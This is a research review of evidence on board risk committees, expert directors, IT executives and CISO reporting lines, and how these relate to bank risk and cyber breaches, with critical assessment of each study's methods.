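The best test of board committees would be to assign them to companies at random. Nobody has done that, but a US banking law came fairly close. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk management across the company. Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018.

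The law makes reverse causality a less likely explanation, because a bank above the threshold had to create a committee whether or not it had just had a bad year. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

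Balasubramanyan and colleagues mainly compared banks that the law forced to add a committee with banks that already had one. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, and by about as much in both groups, so they concluded that the new committees had no effect. They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, which should be fairly similar apart from the legal requirement, and again found no effect. Neither method showed that appointing a chief risk officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that it increased risk.

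In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) followed banks from 2003 to 2018 and also found that banks forced to add a committee did not become less risky. Banks with voluntary committees, defined as committees created before 2010, had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices moved more from day to day. When those committees had more members with experience of risk, the banks also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took.

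Boards that want a risk committee probably differ from other boards in many ways, so any benefit seen in the voluntary group may not come from the committees themselves. The law helped to solve this problem for boards that were required to form a committee, but not for those that chose to. Voluntary committees also had no clear benefit in the financial crisis. Of 61 large banks in 2006, 24 had a risk committee, and Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that these banks took less risk or performed better in 2007 and 2008.

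The test of forced committees also has weaknesses. Stulz (2021), an earlier summary of the research also titled *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, notes that most banks covered by the requirement already had a committee, so the law forced relatively few to change. Some of those few might have added one anyway, since about 54% of banks below the original threshold had one by 2018. With so few banks affected, a study could easily miss a modest benefit.

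Forced committees could also fail because they spend their time on the wrong things. Stulz and colleagues interviewed chairs of bank risk committees and concluded that they actively monitored management. The chairs spoke to chief risk officers without going through the chief executive. But they estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of their committees' meeting time, which left less for risks that no regulator had asked about.

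### Committees and the power of risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), an earlier study of banks, found a benefit, unlike the Dodd-Frank studies. It scored the risk management of 72 large US bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. For the other two parts, a bank scored higher if the board committee in charge of risk had an independent director who had worked in finance, and if the committee met more often than average.

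Pay is a crude but sensible measure of power. A trader who makes the bank $100 million a year can probably ignore a badly paid risk officer three levels below the chief executive, but would find it harder to ignore one of the five best-paid people in the company. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the chief risk officer was among the five best paid in only about a fifth of bank-years.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period, a bank with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next. This held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with its own past, so permanent differences in management quality cannot explain the result.

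They are cautious about attributing the lower risk to the risk officer. A bank might respond to a scare by both cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer, and they say this is very difficult to distinguish from a real effect of the risk officer. Their further tests suggest that such responses do not explain the whole result. But they also found that banks with high tail risk in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management for the following decade. That looks like a lasting difference in culture, with more risk-tolerant banks choosing both more risk and weaker controls.

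The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee or a chief risk officer made a difference, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how strong those arrangements were. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or someone they counted as equivalent, so having one no longer distinguished the banks. A bank could meet the legal requirement with a risk officer whom nobody listened to. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012. One case proves little, but it does show that having both doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses.

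The bank studies cast doubt on whether creating a committee reduces risk by itself. They offer some evidence that expertise on the committee and a powerful risk officer reduce risk, but the banks chose to have these, so other differences between banks may explain the result.

The comparison with cyber security is also imperfect because banks make money by taking risks. A good risk committee may give the board enough confidence to take more of them, so a bank's share price could move as much as before even if the board is making better decisions. A retailer can save money by spending less on protecting its customer database, but it gains nothing from the theft of that data. If a committee improves a company's security, breaches should eventually fall.

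### Cyber rules as tests

The cyber study closest to the Dodd-Frank research is *Across the Pond* (Klein, Manini and Shi, 2021), which examines how the boards of more than 2,000 US companies responded to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law. The law applies to foreign companies with users in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The study compares what companies told shareholders in the year before June 2015, when EU governments approved the proposal, with what they said in the year after its adoption in May 2016.

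The share of boards that discussed cyber risk in these documents rose from about 11% to 23%, and the share that explicitly assigned oversight of it to the board or a committee rose from about 9% to 17%. Klein and colleagues then found that companies whose boards had made larger changes, including adding directors with relevant expertise, were less likely to suffer an attack or breach from 2017 to 2019.

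The study counted breaches that occurred after the board changes. The companies that made the largest changes faced more cyber risk to begin with, so one might have expected them to suffer more breaches later, but they suffered fewer. Together with the timing, this is some evidence that the board changes helped.

But the GDPR did not require companies to set up committees, and Klein and colleagues describe the changes as voluntary. A company that reacts quickly to a new law at board level may also be quick to fix its software. Some boards may have been responding to an earlier breach, which would make the changes look more effective than they were, as in the fixed effects example. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the GDPR. Companies that did more business in Europe did not change their boards more than others, which is odd if the GDPR was the main reason. Klein and colleagues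 acknowledge that prominent attacks in those years probably played a part.

Neither the SEC's nor New York's cyber rules require a board committee, so they do not offer a better test of committees. New York's rule could eventually help to test independent assurance, because it requires independent audits only for the largest companies it covers. Researchers could compare companies just above the size threshold with companies just below it, much as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did with banks. They would need several years of data, and the last of New York's amendments took effect only in November 2025.

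## Statistical studies of expert directors, executives and reporting lines

The bank studies suggested that expertise on a committee and a powerful risk officer may matter more than having a committee. Several cyber studies test something similar. They compare breaches at companies with and without directors or executives who have an IT background, or they look at how senior the head of IT is. The results for executives are moderately encouraging, but those for directors are too fragile to rely on. There is hardly any evidence on whether it matters who the CISO reports to, although security professionals have argued about it for more than a decade.

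### Directors with a technology background

Some directors learn about technology by sitting on another company's board. In *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, looking at whether the chief executive had worked in IT and whether the board had ties to technology firms, such as a bank director who also sits on a software company's board. The chief executive's IT experience and the board's ties each reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies relative to smaller ones, and the two effects reinforced each other.

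Li and colleagues thought company size could matter in either direction, because a large company has more money for security but also more bureaucracy and more people who resist change. Their result suggests that the money matters more. However, even the smaller companies in the sample are in the Fortune 500, and a difference between larger and smaller companies does not establish that technology ties reduce breaches across the whole group.

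The result is also hard to reconcile with Hsu and Wang's finding that companies with busier directors had more reported incidents, because a seat on a software company's board takes up a director's time as well as teaching them something. The findings could both be right if what directors learn there outweighs the lost time. But a tie to a technology firm is a loose measure of learning, since the director might be a retired retail executive who chairs the software company's pay committee.

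An earlier study by Hsu and Wang, *Exploring the Association between Board Structure and Information Security Breaches* (2014), examined the make-up of boards at S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2009. They searched four national newspapers and two technology news sites for reports of breaches. The odds of a reported breach were about 3% lower for each extra year in the directors' average age, and about 15% higher for each ten-point rise in the percentage of independent directors. Breaches are so rare that the odds are almost the same as the probability. Hsu and Wang argue that older directors have more experience and that insiders know the company's risks better.

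The finding on independence is doubtful. Independent directors make up only 17% of the average board in the data, but US stock exchanges have required most listed companies to have majority-independent boards since the early 2000s. The variable may therefore not measure independence in the usual sense.

Hsu and Wang also concluded that larger boards have fewer breaches. That result comes from a model in which the effect of board size depends on the directors' ages. For a board with an average age and an average spread of ages, the terms nearly cancel out, so an extra director makes almost no difference. Board size has no significant effect in the simpler versions of the model.

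Their test of IT expertise was much smaller and found no effect. They had data on directors' IT background and experience for only 823 observations, from 2008 and 2009. About 1% of observations in the full sample involved a breach, so these 823 would include about eight breaches, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymised working paper, has far more data, covering 3,811 US public companies and 428 disclosed incidents from 2010 to 2021. It counts directors as experts if they have an IT-related degree. Companies with a higher proportion of experts on the board did not have significantly fewer incidents overall, or fewer malware attacks. But they had fewer incidents of phishing (tricking staff into giving away passwords or other information), misconfiguration (incorrect security settings) and unauthorised access. An increase of one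 standard deviation in the proportion of experts was associated with 5.5% to 7.5% fewer of these incidents.

The working paper attributes this to expert directors making the company more alert to security. Companies with more of them used more security-related words in their annual reports, but there was no sign that they spent more on IT. The measure of spending is crude, though, because companies rarely publish their IT budgets. The study used general overheads instead, which also include advertising and office salaries.

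Expert directors were so rare that the result may be due to chance. On average, they made up 0.1% of a board. If a typical board has ten members, about one board in a hundred had an expert, or roughly 220 of the 22,106 company-years. At the sample's average rates, those 220 company-years would contain fewer than one incident of each of the three kinds. If these companies reported none by chance, the analysis would show a strong protective effect.

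The percentages also look modest only because they are for an increase of one standard deviation, which is about a tenth of a director. By the same estimates, adding one expert to a board of ten would cut phishing incidents by 60% and unauthorised access by 75%, which is hard to believe for one director with a computing degree.

The working paper tries to account for companies choosing their own directors. It predicts which companies would appoint an expert from the number of expert directors in their state after the state adopted a law requiring companies to disclose breaches. This method works only if the laws affect reported breaches solely through board appointments, but a disclosure law also affects the number of reported breaches directly.

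The study found that companies with more experts had fewer records exposed. But it counted a company without a breach as having zero records exposed, so this could just mean that those companies had fewer breaches. It also found that companies tended to add experts after a breach and then had fewer breaches over the next few years. Many of these companies would probably have had fewer breaches anyway, as with those that set up committees after a breach.

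Directors' experience may affect what a company discloses as well as how secure it is. In a doctoral dissertation at Temple University, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, Gao (2023) studied how quickly companies notified the SEC of a material breach after it had become public elsewhere. Companies notified the SEC sooner when their IT executives were better paid, and later when their other executives were better paid. Companies also tended to be slower to notify the SEC when their directors had social ties to companies that had suffered breaches.

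Gao interprets the delay as a sign that these directors investigate more carefully. They may also be wary of disclosure after seeing how it hurt the other company. Either way, a study based on SEC filings could record fewer or later breaches at companies with experienced directors, even if those companies were no more secure.

### Who counts as an expert

The share of boards with an expert depends heavily on the definition. It was about 1% by the working paper's definition. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that fewer than 15% of public companies disclosed having a director with cyber security experience. Yet EY found that 71% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned cyber security in at least one director's biography in 2024, about twice the share in its earliest figures. Fortune 100 companies are much larger, but size can hardly explain all of the difference.

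A degree is a poor guide to what a director knows today. The working paper would count someone who studied computer science in 1985 and then spent a career in sales as an expert, but not a former CISO with a history degree. Biographies are an imperfect guide too, because companies write them partly to impress investors. EY also found that 72% of Fortune 100 companies said they wanted cyber security expertise on the board, up from 19% in its earliest figures. Such companies have a reason to mention cyber security in a director's biography even if the director's only experience of it was as a chief executive with a CISO on staff.

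Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that expert directors reduce breaches by 20%, but half of the directors a study counts as experts know little about security. The study would then find a reduction of only about 10%, which is very hard to detect with a few hundred breaches. Studies that found no benefit are therefore not strong evidence that real experts don't help. Poor measures also don't fully explain why Frank found more breaches at companies with most kinds of expert director. Companies that face more attacks may be more likely to recruit them.

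### Chief executives and finance chiefs

The same three researchers have published opposite results for chief executives. In 2017, Haislip and colleagues found that companies whose chief executive had IT expertise had roughly 70% higher odds of reporting a breach. Companies whose finance chief had IT expertise had less than half the odds of other companies. An executive counted as an expert if their biography listed a degree in computer science, electrical engineering or information systems, or an earlier job in IT.

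The introduction to that paper describes a matched comparison of 265 breached companies with 265 that had not been breached. But the published results come from the full S&P 1500 sample, with 127 breaches and no matching. The comparison therefore depends much more on the statistical adjustments for size, debt and other traits than the introduction suggests.

It also depends on very few breaches. About 12 of the 127 happened at companies whose chief executive was an IT expert, compared with about nine if those companies had been breached at the same rate as the others. Companies whose finance chief was an IT expert had about four breaches, compared with an expected seven or eight. Neither difference was statistically significant before the adjustments, and both were borderline afterwards.

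The paper also reports that no company had a breach while it had both a technology committee and a chief executive or chief financial officer with IT expertise. The sample included only about 40 such company-years, in which one would expect about 0.5 breaches, so the lack of breaches is no evidence that the combination works.

*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) extended the study period to 2017. This time, companies whose chief executive had IT expertise had fewer reported breaches, while the result for finance chiefs stayed the same. The association was clearest for chief information officers. Companies with one in the top management team had fewer breaches of every type studied, whereas the 2017 paper had found no detectable difference between companies with and without a chief information officer.

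The most obvious reason for the reversal is the longer period, since four more years of data could easily change a result that rests on about three extra breaches. The researchers also changed their explanation. In 2017 they argued that an expert chief executive helps a company detect and report breaches, while in 2021 they presented IT expertise as a way to reduce the risk.

The later paper deserves more weight because it covers more years and its results held up in a matched sample. Li and colleagues' finding for chief executives at larger companies is also consistent with its results. Two papers report the finance chief result, but both cover 2005 to 2013, so together they support it less strongly than two studies of different periods would.

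Companies do not choose executives at random. A company that hires a chief executive with a computing background may already depend heavily on technology and employ better engineers. If so, the chief executive's expertise would be associated with fewer breaches even if the chief executive never discussed security. These studies can still inform a board's choice of chief executive, but the evidence is about executives, and a part-time director with the same degree may not have the same effect.

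### IT and security chiefs in top management

Companies may also be more secure when the head of IT is senior enough to influence other executives. *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a breach between 2003 and 2008.

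An early version of the research, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status in a Top Management Team*, covers 232 breaches at public companies. The odds of a breach were about 31% lower where an IT executive was in the top team, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 54% lower to 6% higher.

Kwon and colleagues identified these executives from a database of executive pay that mainly covers the best-paid people at each company. In practice, the study therefore tests whether the head of IT is among the company's highest earners, much as Ellul and Yerramilli's did for banks' risk officers. It would miss an influential IT chief on a modest salary and include a well-paid one without influence.

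The early version also covered weaknesses in IT controls, which are useful to study because they can be discovered without a break-in. US law requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. An assessment might show, for example, that former employees can still log in to the accounting system. Companies with an IT executive in the top team had about half the odds of reporting such a weakness. This result is some of the better evidence that an executive's rank matters, because it concerns the controls themselves. However, it covers only systems that affect the accounts, and a well-run company might have both better controls and a better-paid IT chief.

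Companies that had lost their IT executive had nearly three times the odds of a breach. The departures may have disrupted security work, but some of those executives may have lost their jobs because of a breach.

Most of these executives were probably in charge of IT as a whole, so the findings are weak evidence about CISOs. Gao's dissertation examines CISOs in the top management teams of S&P 1500 companies, but the outcome it measures is innovation. Companies with a CISO in the top team became more innovative on average. Companies were more likely to appoint one when others in their industry had done so or had suffered breaches. Companies in heavily attacked industries would therefore be more likely to have a CISO in the top team, which would make a simple comparison of breach rates misleading.

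### Who the CISO reports to

The usual objection to having a CISO report to the chief information officer is that the two have different priorities. TechTarget's *Ideal CISO reporting structure is to high-level business leaders* argues that the arrangement gives the chief information officer a veto over security, and that companies may then launch services with inadequate protection to meet deadlines. Suppose the chief information officer has promised customers a new app by 1 November, and in late October the CISO finds that it exposes their addresses. The chief information officer can launch it anyway and fix the problem later, and the chief executive may never hear about it.

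Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* describes a similar conflict, in which a chief information officer wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while a CISO wants to keep the amount small enough to protect at a reasonable cost.

Moving the CISO elsewhere also has drawbacks. The chief information officer's staff usually install updates and close old accounts, so a CISO in another department has to persuade them to do it. TechTarget also warns that a CISO under the finance chief may have no staff or dedicated budget, and that reporting to a chief risk officer works only if the company already manages risk well. In many cases, it prefers that the CISO report to the chief executive. But a busy chief executive may have less time for the CISO than a chief information officer would.

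The most specific figures on outcomes come from a survey of more than 9,000 respondents around the world by PwC and two trade magazines, *CSO* and *CIO*. According to *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (McNeil, 2014), the survey found that organisations whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The previous year's survey found differences in the same direction.

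These figures could easily reflect the size of the organisation. A company with 200 employees may have no chief information officer, so its security chief reports to the chief executive, and its losses are small because the company is small. A bank with 50,000 employees has a chief information officer, and one incident can cost it millions. In a survey that included both, reporting to the chief information officer would be associated with higher losses even if it had no effect on security. McNeil mentions no adjustment for size. Losses are also hard to estimate, and a few very large ones can shift the average considerably.

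The same article quotes John Pescatore, who debated the question in a security newsletter, as saying there was "zero real-world correlation" between security and reporting to the chief information officer. His claim is also stronger than the evidence allows, since nobody seems to have tested it adequately. TechTarget cites research by the consultancy Nemertes that found better security, by "objective metrics", where the CISO reported to a senior business executive, but it does not give the metrics or the size of the difference.

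Gao tested reporting lines more carefully, but used profit as the outcome. Companies with greater security awareness had lower operating income, and this association was weaker where the CISO reported to someone outside IT. A board could infer that security costs the business less under that arrangement. The finding is not evidence about break-ins, because a company can save money on security for years before anyone attacks it.

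Most other data only describe current practice, and the figures vary widely. *Reviewing National Cybersecurity Awareness for Users and Executives in Africa* (2019) cites a 2017 global survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, in which 63% of CISOs reported through the chief information officer and 21% to the chief executive or the board. Security Intelligence (2018) reported PwC figures of 24% for the chief information officer, 40% for the chief executive and 27% for the board. The newsletter Material-Incidents used companies' annual reports and found that nearly 40% of CISOs reported to a chief information officer.

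Differences in who took part probably explain some of the disagreement between surveys. In a survey by Splunk, which sells security software, 84% of CISOs in healthcare said they reported to the chief executive, compared with 34% in financial services. A survey with many hospitals would therefore produce a much higher figure than one with many banks.

Another problem is that "reports to" can mean several things. PwC's percentages add up to more than 100, and Security Intelligence suggests they probably include secondary reporting lines. A chief information officer might set a CISO's pay and approve the security budget while the CISO briefs the audit committee four times a year. One survey may record this CISO as reporting to the chief information officer and another as reporting to the board. A study that relies on the organisation chart cannot distinguish this CISO from one who has never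 met a director.

Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, studied companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. People hired for a newly created post tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the chief information officer. This may be because companies create the post when security has the chief executive's attention, perhaps after a breach, and move it into IT once that attention fades. If so, comparing companies by reporting line partly means comparing companies at different stages after a crisis.

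These studies barely address whether the CISO can speak to directors directly, which is the more relevant question for boards. Some contact is now common at large companies. EY found that 84% of Fortune 100 companies named at least one manager, such as the CISO or chief information officer, who briefs the board on cyber security, up from 18% in its earliest figures. But these briefings could range from a frank private meeting every quarter to a short annual slide presentation that the chief executive has already edited.

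Better data may come from the disclosures that companies make under the SEC's 2023 rule. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, are using a language model to extract CISOs' reporting lines and experience from these disclosures. They plan to test whether CISOs who report more independently work at companies that are better prepared to respond to incidents, and to link the results to what happens after real breaches. The link to real breaches will matter most, because preparedness is measured from the companies' descriptions of themselves.

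## Interviews and surveys of directors and security chiefs

Statistical studies that count the experts on a board cannot show what those experts do in meetings. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed directors and the people who brief them. They concluded that directors without a security background mostly provide symbolic rather than substantive oversight, meaning that it looks diligent but does little to test or change what management does. Most of the non-expert directors in the study thought they could do the job without an expert. Another interview study argues that boards should not put their effort into recruiting one.

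### Who took part

Lowry and colleagues at Virginia Tech interviewed 20 directors, 11 executives in charge of cyber security and 7 consultants who advise boards. Five of the directors had managed cyber security themselves, and the researchers counted them as experts. For three of the directors, the researchers also interviewed a CISO who reported to that director, which gave two accounts of the same oversight.

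The researchers found participants through snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. This is a practical way to reach busy directors, but people who agree to spend 50 minutes talking about cyber security probably care about it more than most, so the typical board may be less attentive to it than the boards in the study.

Lowry and colleagues also found that fewer than 15% of 1,000 US public companies disclosed a director with cyber security experience, while all of them disclosed a financial expert. The count is from 2020, so it is rather old, but a later study of the S&P 500 found much the same. OODA Loop's *Boards Still Lack Cybersecurity Expertise* reports that in the later study 88% of boards had no cyber expert, and only seven boards had a current or former CISO.

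### What boards without an expert do

Expert and non-expert directors oversaw cyber risk in much the same ways. They heard from the CISO at least once a year, took training, read consultants' reports and asked questions. The experts in the study thought these activities achieved much less when directors did not understand the subject.

One expert director described the typical briefing as a "dialogue of the deaf". Directors without security expertise often asked something general, such as "How are we doing?", or whether a breach in the news could happen to their company. Some used lists of questions published by professional bodies. The questions are sensible, but a director also has to know how to interpret the answers. Suppose the CISO tells a director that the company tests its backups every quarter. A director who has run a security team might then ask when the company last restored an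 entire system from those backups and how long that took, while one who hasn't will probably go on to the next question.

Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) likewise reports that boards mostly listen, although 95% of CISOs update them regularly. The security research firm IANS and its partners based the report on responses from 663 CISOs and only 17 directors, so it gives mainly the CISOs' side.

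Non-expert boards also relied on the CISO to teach them. Nearly all the CISOs in Lowry and colleagues' study gave directors some training, which is harmless in itself, but some also told the board what a good security programme looks like, how advanced the company's own programme should be and what kind of audit to order. One found a published list of ten questions that boards should ask their CISO and gave the directors written answers before they had asked any of them. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the CISO sets the terms on which the board supervises him or her.

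Extra effort by directors did not necessarily help. One non-expert director volunteered to meet the chief information officer and the CISO regularly to go through security issues in depth. The director found the meetings overwhelming, and the chief information officer described them as three or four hours of training. The meetings may make the director a better overseer, but they left the two executives less time for security.

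### What experts do differently

In the study's best example of substantive oversight, a director who was also a working chief information officer suggested an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what she was worried about, she answered that she could not know without a review. The company's CISO welcomed her intervention, comparing it to a kick, and told the researchers that without her there would have been no outside review and probably no system for measuring the security programme's progress.

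This account is fairly convincing because both people described the same events, and the CISO had little to gain from admitting that the programme had needed a push. However, a board without an expert could still require an outside review every two years. It would find it harder to interpret the results and notice what the reviewers left out.

Lowry and colleagues report that another expert director questioned a CISO and concluded that the CISO focused on keeping intruders out and had thought too little about those who got in. The company replaced the CISO. The director doubted that the rest of the board would have seen the problem.

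Expert directors can affect a CISO's work before the board meets. One CISO said that presenting to a board is more demanding when it includes an expert. Another warned that expert directors may get too involved and take up the security team's time.

In these examples, a director's attention led to an outside review or a new CISO. Most research on boards does not trace a board's influence that far. Still, nobody can tell from an interview whether the changes prevented a break-in.

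### Filtered reports

A CISO who wants a bonus, or whose boss does, has a reason to leave bad news out of a board presentation. One CISO in the study had worked for a chief information officer who always wanted performance to look as good as possible, even when the security plan was behind schedule. Direct access to the board is less useful if the CISO's boss controls the slides, because the board might not hear the truth even if the CISO presents in person every quarter.

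People rarely admit to misleading their own board, so the researchers asked about other companies. They also surveyed another 33 CISOs, whose median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. This is weak evidence of how common filtering is, because only about 2% of the invited CISOs took part and they were guessing about other people's behaviour. But only one of the 33 put the figure at zero, so CISOs evidently regard filtering as a normal hazard of the job.

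Non-expert directors were less concerned. Some thought CISOs had no reason to hide problems, since a bad audit result could help them get a bigger budget. This is a reasonable point about a CISO who wants money, but one who has already spent it with few results may have a reason to hide problems.

The groups disagreed in the same direction on all three subjects that Lowry and colleagues tallied:

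| People who answered "yes" | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Is filtering by CISOs a concern? | 4 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

The published percentages for non-experts on filtering do not match the counts and imply 5 of 13 instead, but this makes little difference.

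Self-interest could explain much of this pattern. Expert and non-expert directors both benefit if boards value directors like them. CISOs also have a stake, since an expert director may help them get a larger budget, and some would like a board seat themselves. The consultants are more persuasive, because a board with its own expert may need to buy less advice. The table therefore gives some support to the experts' view, but the opinions of interested parties cannot settle whether that view is right.

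### Sincere but symbolic

Earlier researchers' main explanations for symbolic oversight, a show for outsiders or deference to a powerful chief executive, do not fit these interviews very well. The non-expert directors were worried about cyber risk and seemed to be trying to oversee it. CISOs are not powerful in most companies and often sit two or more levels below the chief executive.

Lowry and colleagues combine two theories to explain what they heard. Agency theory predicts that directors will watch managers closely on any major risk, because managers' interests can differ from shareholders'. Institutional theory predicts that organisations unsure how to do something will copy whatever looks proper, such as regulators' guidance, other companies' habits or a professional body's checklist. In the interviews, directors who understood security behaved roughly as agency theory predicts. The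 others copied good practice and believed it was working because they could not tell whether it was.

If this is right, stronger legal pressure on directors may not achieve much, because people who think they are already doing the job properly have no obvious reason to change. Lowry and colleagues expect stronger incentives to have little effect. These directors would not be liable under Delaware's oversight duty either, because someone who sincerely follows a checklist is not acting in bad faith. A rule that required particular actions, such as outside tests of important systems, might do more.

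### How directors rate themselves

Non-expert directors' confidence extends beyond the 15 in the study. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), from the US membership body the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), found that about 73% of 160 respondents agreed that they understood cyber security well enough to oversee it effectively, and only about 9% disagreed. Slightly more, 75%, said the same of their board as a whole. About 27% of 158 respondents thought their board would benefit from recruiting a director with cyber expertise, while 37% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

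One would expect these figures if Lowry and colleagues are right that non-experts cannot see what they are missing, but also if most directors know enough. A survey of confidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. The respondents were also NACD members, who may take more interest in governance than other directors.

The 27% is also hard to interpret because some directors may think they already have an expert. NACD's *Board Directors Have Work to Do on Cybersecurity* describes an earlier survey in which more than three-quarters of boards had at least one cyber expert, according to their directors, about five times the share that Lowry and colleagues found in company disclosures. Directors seem to be generous about who counts as an expert, and a board that believes it has one will see less need to recruit. Yet only three in ten respondents to that survey rated their board's ability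 to oversee a cyber crisis highly.

Directors can become more confident in their oversight without doing much more. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that private company directors thought their oversight of cyber security had improved, although many of their practices had stayed the same or become slightly less common since 2022. For example, the share of boards that reviewed the company's breach response plan fell from 60% to 56%. NACD suggests that directors felt more capable because they had received more education and better information. They may well have learned something, but the experts in Lowry and colleagues' study doubted that short courses could teach enough for substantive oversight.

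NACD found that, in the previous 12 months, 62% of public company boards had checked whether their directors' own liability insurance would cover a cyber incident, while 46% had evaluated the cyber security consequences of major strategic decisions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because insurance comes up for renewal every year and a company may go a year without a major strategic decision. Even so, one such decision can bring a lot of risk, as Marriott's purchase of Starwood shows.

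Directors are much less confident in the value of their companies' spending on cyber security. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 330 non-executive directors in several regions, and only 10% were strongly confident in it. This is hard to reconcile with the NACD figures, because someone who understands security well enough to oversee it should have some idea whether the company is spending its security budget well. The wording may explain part of the gap, since Gartner counted only strong confidence and the 73% includes directors who "somewhat" agreed. Only 26% strongly agreed that their own understanding was sufficient.

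### The case against recruiting experts

In *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (*Harvard Business Review*, April 2026), professors Jeffrey Proudfoot of Bentley University and Stuart Madnick of MIT agree that boards lack cyber expertise but argue that adding experts is the wrong remedy. They cite a study of 239 directors on the cybersecurity committees of 62 companies. Only 16 of the directors had relevant practical experience, and one had a formal education in the subject.

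Their main objection is that technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Even an interviewee who lives in Silicon Valley and is the technology specialist on several boards struggles to keep up. But most directors have long experience of hiring and judging executives, so Proudfoot and Madnick want boards to concentrate on choosing a good security chief and supervising that person well. Directors should look at how clearly the security chief briefs them and how he or she performs in real incidents and simulated attacks, and consider a replacement if the performance is poor. They can hire consultants for technical depth.

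Many companies and investors have joined this argument. The SEC received 83 letters that discussed its abandoned plan to make companies disclose directors' cyber expertise. Lowry and colleagues counted 48 against the plan and 27 in favour. Opponents worried that there were too few specialists, that small companies would lose the competition for them, and that a specialist might contribute little on other subjects. Non-expert directors made similar points in the interviews. One said directors were in "the judgment business", not the expertise business, and some feared the rest of the board would leave everything to the expert.

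Lowry and colleagues accept that cybersecurity experts are scarce but doubt that scarcity explains why so few boards have one. A large company could probably attract a former CISO if it tried, and a board that does not want to give up an existing seat can add a new one. The lack of an expert is easier to justify at a small company.

### Can a non-expert judge a security chief?

Proudfoot and Madnick's alternative depends on directors being able to tell a good CISO from a bad one, and their own team's earlier work gives reason to doubt that they can. In *The Importance of Board Member Actions for Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management*, Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues (2023) warned boards not to treat a CISO's apparent credibility as sufficient. They quoted a director who said that once the presenter seems credible, "the board is kind of done with the issue". A consultant in Lowry and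 colleagues' study had watched talented CISOs use their charm to reassure boards while things were going badly. In the case of the company that replaced its CISO, an expert director spotted the problem.

Simulated attacks are a partial answer. In a rehearsal of a ransomware attack, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, any director can see whether the CISO knows who has the authority to shut down the website, but not whether the backup software has stopped copying the customer database. An independent tester could find that out, so the alternative would work much better alongside regular outside tests. The experts in Lowry and colleagues' study replied that non-experts struggle to decide which tests they need and to judge the consultants' work. Those tasks are difficult, but probably less so than judging the whole security programme.

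The argument that expertise goes out of date is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A CISO who retired five years ago may not recognise the latest attack tools, but can probably still notice an evasive answer or a missing test result. But some experts fall behind in more basic ways. The CISO whom the company replaced had long experience in security but ideas that the director considered old-fashioned, and such a person could just as easily join a board.

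Proudfoot and Madnick report more interviews, with over 75 directors and executives, but say less about what the interviewees thought. The total probably combines the 35 people in the 2023 paper with the 42 whom the same team interviewed for *Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom* (Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues, 2026). The first 22 of those 42 interviews were originally about how companies deal with cyber regulations. Proudfoot and Madnick do not say how many interviewees opposed recruiting experts. In 2023 the team reported that directors were divided about this, and called it "critical" to have at least one person with cyber knowledge on the board. New interviews may have changed the researchers' minds, but Proudfoot and Madnick do not explain the change.

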